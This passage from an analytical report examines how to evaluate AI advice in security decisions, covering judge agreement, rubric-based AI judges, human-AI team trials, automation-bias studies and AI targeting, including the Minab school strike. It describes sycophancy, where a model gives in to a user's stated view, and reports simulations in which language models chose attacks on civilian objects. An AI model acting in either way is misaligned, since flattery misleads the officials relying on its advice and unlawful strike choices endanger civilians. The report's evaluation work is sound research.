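When no answerable question resembles the decision closely enough, an evaluator can look for signs of expertise in the ratings themselves. The most common sign is agreement among the judges, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the judges would not all make the same mistake. Suppose five judges each have a 70% chance of being right about whether a plan is sound. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree 58% of the time, and the majority is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same errors because they learned the same doctrine, they agree every time, but the majority is right only 70% of the time.

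The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index needs only one judge. It rests on the idea that an expert should give different ratings to different cases and the same rating to the same case:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance among a judge's average ratings of different plans, multiplied by the number of times the judge rated each plan. Inconsistency is the variance among the judge's repeated ratings of the same plan. Suppose two judges each rate three plans twice, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the second round comes late enough, or the plans are disguised well enough, that the judges do not recognise them.

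| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 9, 8 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Second judge | 8, 5 | 4, 7 | 6, 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.44 |

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index divides how much a judge's ratings vary between different plans by how much they vary when the judge rates the same plan again. An evaluator can safely ignore a judge with a low index, because the ratings are mostly noise. A high index shows that the ratings reflect something real about the plans, but not necessarily their quality, so it doesn't prove expertise. A judge who gave each plan one point per page would have an infinite index, because he would give the same plan the same rating every time. A language model at a temperature of zero could have one too. If a whole staff college teaches that blockades work, all its graduates can earn a high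 index by consistently rating blockades too highly.

Peer prediction addresses a different weakness, which is that judges may say what they think the ministry wants to hear. In the Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, each judge gives an answer and also predicts how the other judges will answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the judges predicted:

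score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, and judges receive an additional score for accurate predictions. Suppose that 40% of a panel call the blockade memo unsound, but the panel's average prediction was 25%. Judges who answered "unsound" score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, while those who answered "sound" score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, so the minority scores higher. This makes sense if some judges have noticed a flaw that they expect most colleagues to miss, while the others don't suspect one.

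Prelec showed that judges scored by his method do best by answering honestly, provided the other judges do too. The proof assumes a large panel whose members start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A panel of six retired officers hardly meets those assumptions. More importantly, the method rewards honest opinions even if they are wrong. If every judge sincerely believes that blockades work, nobody gives the surprising answer that the method is meant to reward.

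### Rubrics and AI judges

Experts are expensive and inconsistent, so evaluators increasingly ask them to write down their criteria and leave the grading to a language model. A 1970 study by Goldberg, which Kahneman and Klein describe, offers some support for this. Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same rule every time. But Goldberg could check both against independent diagnoses. Without such a check, evaluators can't tell whether the rule a model has copied is a good one.

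The largest public example in law and finance is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI. Its 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for each task, with 19,356 criteria in all. Each criterion describes one thing that an answer either does or doesn't do, and carries a weight from −10 to 10. One negative criterion penalises an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Other experts who reviewed the rubrics agreed with 93.9% of the judgements about what the criteria should be.

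Applying the criteria was harder. Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts grade the same answers to 101 tasks and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.59, even though the rubrics are meant to be objective. The benchmark's AI judge had a kappa of 0.60 with the experts. It can therefore replace a second expert without much loss of agreement, but that expert's grades were also far from certain.

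A ministry could write a similar rubric for blockade memos, with nine points for estimating the chance of war and minus eight for a fuel figure without a source. A machine could then apply the process criteria to thousands of memos. But a memo would earn no points for a good idea that the rubric's writers had not foreseen, and new ideas are one of the main reasons to consult an adviser.

Goldfarb and colleagues at Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges, describe a more elaborate procedure. Senior experts explain how they evaluate particular AI answers, the company turns their reasoning into written standards, and other experts apply the standards to a set of examples. Engineers then adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the experts' labels. So far the company has validated the procedure on news reporting. Two experts agreed on whether answers were politically neutral with an alpha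 of 0.72. The AI judge matched the experts' settled verdicts with an F1 of 0.86, on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1.

The expert standards seem to matter. The AI judge built on them agreed with the experts about which sources were bad at a kappa of 0.79, while two AI agents that wrote their own rubrics reached 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the agents never saw the experts' labels. Even the expert-guided judge had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts when rating the quality of the sources in a whole answer. That low correlation matters for strategic advice, because officials care about the memo as a whole. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that another panel might have set different standards.

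Business strategy is a closer comparison to diplomatic and military decisions. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi and colleagues (2025) had language models and human experts rank business models. Single evaluations by the language models were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble the experts' rankings. Combining evaluations reduces errors that vary from one prompt or model to another, but not errors that all the models share, including any they share with the experts.

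Agreement with experts is weak evidence that an AI judge is right unless the experts are usually right. Suppose experts correctly judge whether a plan will work 60% of the time, and an AI judge gives the same verdict in 90% of cases. The AI judge could be right anywhere from 50% to 70% of the time. Investors can eventually see which companies failed and correct the experts' verdicts, but a ministry cannot see whether a plan it rejected would have worked.

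### A protocol for rating advice

A ministry that still wants expert ratings can take steps to avoid known errors. Suppose it collects 40 memos responding to the same requests, half from the AI system and half from its own staff. The staff memos provide the human baseline that the scenario benchmarks lacked. Officers' ratings of AI-written military plans are also hard to interpret without such a baseline.

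The evaluator puts all the memos into one format, with similar lengths and no names, so that the judges rate the advice and not its author. This blinding can fail because many readers recognise a language model's style, so the judges should also guess the source of each memo. A judge guessing at random would get 26 or more of the 40 memos right only about 4% of the time. If a judge scores that high, their ratings may partly reflect their opinion of AI.

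A few memos should appear twice, with changed names and wording, so that the evaluator can calculate each judge's CWS index. Others should contain a planted fault, such as a fuel figure that contradicts the attached documents. These faults are the only part of the exercise for which the evaluator knows the correct answer. A judge who misses most of them has probably not read closely enough to assess the rest.

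Each judge then rates the memos alone and records the scores before any discussion. Friedman cites research showing that discussion can reduce individual biases when group members hold diverse views, but can also suppress unusual opinions or push like-minded groups to extremes. The evaluator can let the judges discuss the memos, have them rate again, and keep both sets of scores. If five judges gave different scores at first but all agree after a general speaks, the first set is the better evidence.

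Finally, the report to the minister should show the spread of the ratings and the reasons for any dissent. If four judges give a memo 8 and one gives it 2, the average is 6.8, the same as if all five had thought it fairly good. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) uses the term "qualification attrition" for the way assumptions, doubts and dissent disappear as analysis passes through summaries to the person who authorises a decision. The paper is conceptual and offers no data, but reporting only the average would be a clear example. The judge who gave the 2 may be the only one who has worked in the port and knows that most of the fuel arrives by pipeline, which the ministry can check before it sends the navy.

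## Do people decide better with the advice?

A memo that experts rate highly may not help the officials who read it. They may ignore good advice, or follow bad advice they would never have arrived at alone. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, therefore judge an AI adviser by how much it improves on what the expert would have achieved alone, minus the cost of the expert's time. They cite a survey that found 56 papers from 2020 to 2023 in which people with AI help did worse than they could have done alone.

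A government can measure the value that advice adds even to a decision it will make only once. Because it can't rerun its ceasefire talks, it can give many teams the same fictional talks and choose at random which teams get advice. This is Holland's statistical solution, with the teams as units and the advice as the action.

### A trial with a planted error

Suppose each team has three hours to decide whether to trade a strip of ground for the right to monitor the other side's withdrawal. A report in the briefing pack shows that the monitors would have no road into the valley the troops will leave through, so the monitoring clause is worthless as drafted. A third of the teams get no advice, a third get a memo that points out the missing road, and a third get an equally well-written memo that wrongly states that the monitors can reach the valley. Because the organisers wrote the scenario,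 they know which memo is right without having to know the best peace terms.

Suppose that 60% of the teams without advice reject the clause, compared with 80% of those with the sound memo and 35% of those with the faulty one (all invented figures). Sound advice then helps by 20 percentage points and faulty advice harms by 25. If a share *e* of the adviser's memos contain errors like this one, the average benefit in percentage points is

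20(1 − *e*) − 25*e*

When the share of memos with errors, *e*, is 15%, the benefit is about 13 points, and it disappears when *e* reaches 44%. A trial that used only sound memos would not have shown the harm from flawed ones. This trial shows how low *e* has to be for the advice to be worth having, but not what *e* is in real negotiations.

Officers on a team influence one another's conclusions, so each team counts as one result. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% takes 82 teams per arm, by the formula used earlier for comparing two advisers. Three arms need 246 teams, or 1,230 officers in teams of five. An exercise this large could take months, whereas a trial on real decisions would take decades. An evaluator can use fewer teams by giving each one several scenarios under different conditions, in random order. But a team that catches a planted error may distrust every later memo.

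### Why an accurate adviser may add little

How much a team gains depends on which advice it accepts. Let *a* be the adviser's accuracy, *r* the share of right advice that people accept, and *w* the share of wrong advice that they accept. When they reject advice, they use their own answer. Let *h*₁ be the accuracy of their own answers in the cases the adviser gets right, and *h*₀ their accuracy in the cases it gets wrong. Then

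team accuracy = *a*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*₁] + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*h*₀

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) uses a similar expression to train advisers for the people they will work with. The table assumes that people alone are right 70% of the time, that the adviser is right 85% of the time, and that their errors are independent in every row except the last.

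| What people do with the advice | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 70% |
| Accept 90% of it, right or wrong | 83.5% |
| Accept all of it | 85% |
| Accept 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice | 88.8% |
| The same, but people are right only 30% of the time when the adviser is wrong | 85.2% |

People who accept 90% of right and wrong advice alike do better than they would alone but worse than the adviser. To beat the adviser, they have to reject wrong advice more often than right advice. In the fourth row, for example, the team is right in 88.8% of cases (0.85 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) + 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.7).

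Most of this gain disappears in the last row, where people are less accurate when the advice is wrong. Rejecting wrong advice helps only if people have a better answer of their own, and they often won't if the same things mislead them and the adviser, as a false report might. In this row, people are still right 70% of the time when the advice is right, so their overall accuracy falls to 64%. If they do well enough in those cases to keep their overall accuracy at 70%, the team is right 85.8% of the time.

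Advice can also make people's own judgments less accurate. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. People would therefore be checking least when the AI made a confident mistake. Participants also gave the predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information.

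Wolczynski and colleagues point out that a less accurate model can be the better adviser if it is strong where the expert is weak. Suppose a second adviser is right only 80% of the time, but people are right in 95% of the cases that adviser gets wrong. With the same acceptance rates and people still right 70% of the time overall, the team is right 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.8% with the more accurate adviser, so a ministry that chose its model by accuracy alone would choose the worse adviser.

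### Experiments on security decisions

Most experiments on this subject test for automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a person's tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice even when it is more reliable than the person's own judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both errors with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. They switched more often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively. The effect of knowing about AI followed a curve like the Dunning-Kruger effect,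 in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians did so 9.0% of the time. When only the rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

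The cadets' training may explain the difference, but other explanations are possible. Civilians took the survey in 2022 and cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice they were right 77% of the time, while civilians were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. However, practice scores did not predict automation bias in the adjusted analysis.

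Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these rounds. This probably overstates the groups' distrust of AI. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, and their 516 rounds for cadets are close to the 524 expected if they included every easier round with AI advice. If they did include all of those rounds, a cadet who was right from the start, and whose answer the AI then confirmed, counts as having rejected correct advice.

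The low rate of automation bias in the aircraft task may not carry over to a reliable adviser, because the AI in that task was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A ministry's trial should therefore place its faulty memo after a run of sound ones, as would happen in real use.

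An Australian experiment came closest to the three-arm design. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers each watch 12 short clips and decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had correct AI-style labels on objects, some had incorrect labels and some had none. The labels had no significant effect on whether participants made the right decision.

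One reason may be that the organisers had warned participants that labels could be wrong. The trainees could also see for themselves whether the person held a rifle or a camera, whereas an official can't see on a screen whether an enemy leader will honour a ceasefire. The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Even its most precise estimates allow for correct labels raising accuracy from 70% to about 78%, or lowering it to about 61%.

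The largest military sample comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky. According to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

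These results measure willingness to approve a strike, not whether the decision was right. The participants' reluctance would save lives if the system's targets were unsound, but would put the army at a disadvantage if they were sound. The comparison between sources also cannot show whether participants trusted both the officers and the system too much.

None of these experiments asked an officer, analyst or diplomat to question a language model about strategy and act on the answer, and none used senior officials. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) did survey senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each rated their trust in nine invented AI technologies used in a large war. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. The officers rated technologies on ground, air or space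 platforms and received no advice, though Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decision-making.

### Effects that a score for the advice misses

Even a good memo can narrow a team's thinking, because a team given four options may not look for a fifth. Each team in the ceasefire trial could list every option it considered, and coders who don't know which teams had advice could count them. The coders should also count the different options across all the teams in each arm. Advice might lengthen each team's list from three options to four, while the 82 teams together consider six different options instead of 15. A government that gave every department the same model could lose variety in this way without any department noticing.

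The evaluator can measure dissent by asking team members to record their preferences privately before they see the memo and again before the team decides. If teams with the memo start with as much disagreement as teams without it but end with less, the memo has reduced dissent. That is an improvement if the memo was sound but dangerous if it contained the planted error, so the evaluator should compare the teams that received each version.

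Teams can also state how sure they are of their decision. Suppose that teams without advice are 65% sure on average and right 60% of the time, while teams with advice are 90% sure and right 70% of the time. The advice has improved their decisions but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from five percentage points to 20. An overconfident delegation may not prepare for the possibility that talks fail.

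Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view, reduces the value of advice and makes people overconfident. For the adviser and team in the fourth row of the table, the person and the adviser disagree on 36% of questions with two possible answers. Suppose that the person states a view first, and the adviser gives in half the time when they disagree.

| | Independent adviser | Sycophantic adviser |
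|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it does not know the user's view | 85% | 85% |
| How often it agrees with the user | 64% | 82% |
| How often the user is right when it agrees | 93% | 79% |
| Team accuracy | 88.8% | 79.4% |

A benchmark that leaves out the user's view would give both advisers the same score. Yet with the sycophantic adviser, the team gains only half as much over working alone, and the adviser's agreement is much weaker evidence that the user is right. An evaluator can detect sycophancy by varying the minister's stated view, as with the admiral who favoured a blockade. In the trial, teams could ask the system their own questions, because the way people phrase a question often reveals the answer they want.

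Time pressure affects how well people check advice. Advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts what the person would have done, and Wolczynski and colleagues note that experts need extra time to resolve the contradiction. A delegation with 20 minutes left may accept the AI's memo without reading it, or ignore it. The evaluator can randomly assign deadlines as well as advice, because they would learn little from teams with a whole day to decide about how staff would check advice at the pace of the Iran campaign.

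### From cadets to heads of government

The difference between cadets and civilians is a reason to be cautious about applying results from one group to another. Horowitz, a co-author of both aircraft studies, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues call for tests with mid- and late-career officers and suggest experiments on teams.

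Seniority could improve or worsen the results. Experienced officials may know enough history to spot a bad analogy. They may also trust their own judgement too much, as the officials in Friedman's study did, and so give good advice too little weight, as participants in the fact-checking experiment did. Lushenko found only limited differences in trust between ranks and cites a study in which senior British officers had broadly similar attitudes. This suggests that senior officials may share these attitudes, but people do not always follow advice from systems they say they trust.

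Unlike a cadet at a screen, a head of government may also receive the model's advice through other people. An aide might consult the model, a national security adviser might shorten the aide's memo, and the leader might see one paragraph that doesn't mention AI. Doubts can be lost at each step. A realistic trial would give the advice to the aides and measure what the person playing the leader decides. It would also include people who have something to lose by contradicting that person.

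An evaluator can test whether results from lower ranks apply to ministers by running the same exercise with cadets, majors, colonels and former ministers. If the advice has much the same effect on the first three groups, the evaluator has more reason to expect a similar effect on ministers. If the effect shrinks or reverses with rank, results from cadets are a poor guide. Few former ministers will take part, so the test with them will be weak. With ten who receive advice and ten who do not, the margin of error on the difference in success rates is around 40 percentage points. The evaluator should use the lower ranks' results to predict the former ministers' results in advance, and treat a match as mild evidence that the findings apply to ministers.

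A ministry could also gather evidence from its real decisions. For a random half of its requests to the AI system, officials could record a provisional decision before they open the answer. This would show how often the advice changes their minds, but not whether the changes are improvements. If teams in exercises changed their decision 30% of the time and officials do so only 3% of the time, the advice had much more influence in the exercises than it has in real work. Comparing the final decisions in the two halves would also show whether committing to a view first makes officials less willing to change it.

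## How has AI support for military targeting been tested?

Military targeting decisions range from recognising an enemy tank to judging whether destroying such tanks would help end a war. In between, somebody has to nominate the tank as a target, estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, and choose among possible attacks. Figures are publicly available for several of these levels, though many come from officials or leaks rather than published test reports.

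### Recognising objects

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the data-analytics company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons.

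War on the Rocks reports that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in evaluations at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84% for human analysts. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) traces the figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and adds that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions.

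A single accuracy figure leaves out how often a system raises false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles in an area are tanks, and a system finds 60% of the tanks but also mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for tanks. It will flag 60 tanks and 99 other vehicles, so only 38% of the flagged vehicles will be tanks. Human analysts with the same rate of false alarms would find 84 tanks, but only 46% of the vehicles they flagged would be tanks.

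A system that is less accurate than people can still help them. If Maven misses 40% of tanks, an analyst misses 16%, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same tank only about 6% of the time. But their false alarms also add up, and good camouflage would probably fool both.

The gap between Maven and the analysts may have closed since 2024. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has no independent benchmarks that would show whether it has.

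### Nominating a target

The Israeli system Lavender shows how much a good accuracy figure can leave out. Six Israeli intelligence officers described it to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared their testimony with the Guardian. The officers said that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that the army approved its widespread use after checking a sample of the list and finding it 90% accurate. The army disputes this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

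If 10% of the entries were wrong, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 men with no such link. Assuming a sample of 300 names, the 95% margin of error on that error rate would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the number of men wrongly listed could be from about 2,400 to 5,000.

Even a precise error rate for the list would not show what share of the dead were civilians. Two of the officers said that strikes on low-ranking members typically destroyed whole homes and killed everyone inside. If a strike killed one correctly identified man and four relatives who were not on the list, the error rate would not include the relatives' deaths.

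Human reviewers may have corrected few of the errors. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing but a stamp of approval. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The 90% figure also does not measure strategic value. The sample check tested whether the men belonged to armed groups, so even a list with no errors would not show whether killing them would weaken those groups or help them recruit.

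Another Israeli system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to strike. An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that the system had data on targets but not on candidates that analysts had rejected, because the army had discarded that intelligence. An army needs to keep those records to measure how often such a system would recommend a building that analysts had already ruled out.

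### Estimating and accepting civilian harm

A senior Israeli military source told the Guardian about an algorithm that estimates how many civilians remain in a building and gives a green, yellow or red signal. The source called the measurement "very accurate." An evaluator could test this claim by comparing the estimates with what investigators later found at a random sample of strike sites. The sample has to be random because investigators mostly hear about strikes that went badly, and looking only at those would make the estimates seem too low.

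*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined how much civilian harm models would cause in 90 simulated crises in three regions. It used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all of which now have successors. The models chose actions over several turns, and Drinkall counted how often they attacked civilian objects and dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and the military. Each attack also had a simulated number of civilian casualties.

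All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The average casualty value was 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the simulations, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns.

Unlike the nuclear benchmark, this test has a legal rule that makes some answers wrong. International humanitarian law forbids attacks directed at civilian objects, even if they would shorten the war, so an evaluator can count violations without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

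The casualty values are harder to judge, because the law weighs expected civilian harm against the military advantage of the attack. A model with a higher average may have ignored civilians or chosen more important targets. Attacks on dual-use objects are also sometimes lawful. Drinkall does not claim that the benchmark has objectively correct responses, or that it predicts how systems adapted for military use would behave.

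The simulation also tests models only on targets that are correctly identified. A model that refuses every strike on a target labeled as a school might still recommend striking a school that its database lists as a naval base.

### Rating courses of action

In its 2025 Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, the US Air Force compared plans written by software with plans written by people. An Air Force general said in September 2025 that the software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's options were viable. The Air Force has also reported a much better result, in which 97% of the options from the best software were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options from people, who took about 19 minutes.

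The comparison favours the software because the 97% is the best system's score, which may be partly due to luck. A fairer test would choose the best system on one set of problems and report its score on another, much as Metaculus did with its bots.

If trained staff wrote plans that failed more than half the time, the task may have been unusually hard, the deadline unusually short or the standard very strict. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing who the raters were, what rules they followed and whether they knew which plans the software had written. The rating protocol described earlier, with plans in a common format and a few planted faults, would help distinguish these explanations.

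Viability is also a low standard. An attack on an empty airfield is viable if the aircraft have enough fuel, the weapons suit the target and the timings work. A high viability score shows that the staff can carry out the software's plans, which could save them hours of checking, but it doesn't show that any of the plans is worth carrying out.

### The Iran campaign

The 2026 war against Iran was the first large test in combat. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It cites Pentagon data for a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons.

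These numbers show that the military can find and attack targets very quickly, but not whether the strikes served the aim of the war. Officials told Bloomberg that the first targets were meant to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Planners could have made that aim testable by recording in advance how many missiles and boats they expected Iran to launch in the first week, with and without the strikes.

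Observers could then have checked the forecast that included the strikes. The planners could also have had staff draw up a second list from the same intelligence, without AI, and asked experts to compare the two lists before the war. The experts' verdict would have been a proxy, but more informative than the number of strikes.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ:

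- Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*.
- Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.
- Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.
- Iranian state media reported at least 168 dead children, according to Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

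An article in Lawfare, written before the investigation was complete, gave a higher total of at least 175.

Officials told Bloomberg anonymously how the school became a target, and NDTV summarises their account. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. By 2017, it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. Some US intelligence analysts noted the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

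The danger came from an old label that nobody had corrected, so a better score on image recognition might not have prevented this. A relevant test would measure how many outdated labels the system and its users notice. An outdated label would also affect any estimate of civilian deaths, because an estimate for a naval facility would not include the children in a school.

### What did the inquiries find about AI?

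Early accounts put little blame on AI. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported that anonymous officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the error to people.

Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role to AI. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

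The two accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the database, and others may then have assumed that the software would detect the error. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes, the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Claude's contribution to the choice of this target is also unknown.

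Most of this evidence is second-hand. The claim that personnel relied too much on AI comes from leaks about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, but in October Pentagon leaders planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

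On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, had not adequately verified it and had acted recklessly. This finding concerns the duty to verify a target, which applies with or without AI. The White House responded by attacking the record of the UN Human Rights Council, which had received the report.

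Commentators disagree about how much AI matters here. Lawfare argues that the problem lies in Pentagon practice, citing a mistaken strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make military and legal judgements. Past errors show that armies can make this kind of mistake without AI, but they don't show whether AI makes it more or less common.

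An evaluator could test whether staff rely too much on Maven by adapting the ceasefire trial with the planted error. Two groups of staff would prepare the same list of 200 sites, one with Maven and one without. The evaluator would plant ten sites in the list that had become schools or clinics. If the group with Maven caught three of these and the other group caught seven, the result would support the concern about over-reliance.

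After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many errors the function missed. Testers could estimate that by planting known errors, although by the earlier calculation, even catching 29 out of 29 would show only that the function misses fewer than about 10%.

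The Pentagon also had fewer people to catch such errors. NDTV reports that it had cut about 90% of the staff who worked on reducing civilian harm, and that the Central Command team shrank from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site, though the rules did not require it. If each review took ten minutes (an assumed figure), one person would need about 167 hours to review 1,000 targets, and ten people would need about 17.

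### The case for speed

Commanders have good reason to want faster targeting. A missile launcher may move or fire within minutes, and finding it before then can save a side's own soldiers and civilians. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said the difficulty of gathering and analysing data had limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan. Lyngaas reports that the system Kurilla helped build at Central Command can attack more than 1,000 targets a day.

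Faster software could also make targeting safer. Several targeting experts hope that AI will check proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. Such a check might have found the school in Minab, and staff could not check thousands of sites by hand in a day.

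The argument is strongest for moving targets. The school had been in the same place for years, and the United States chose when to start the war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack with no time to plan.

How much faster targeting reduces safety depends on what people do with the time they save. If software cuts the work on a target list from six hours to ten minutes, staff could spend two hours checking the list and still finish far sooner. If commanders use all the saved time to strike more targets, nobody checks more carefully. War on the Rocks cites a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. Fifty people sharing that work would have three minutes for each decision.

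Tests should therefore measure speed and errors together. An evaluator could give staff the same list with one hour, three hours or six hours to approve it, and count how many planted errors they miss under each deadline. A commander could then decide whether hitting a target two hours sooner is worth the added risk. Speed figures alone are not enough for that decision, and a rule that a person must approve every strike is not enough either. Witnesses told Congress in September that approval may not be enough to give people control, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

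### Who does the testing?

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees independent tests of whether military systems work under realistic conditions. War on the Rocks reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office, which took on much of the work of assuring AI systems, has also lost staff.

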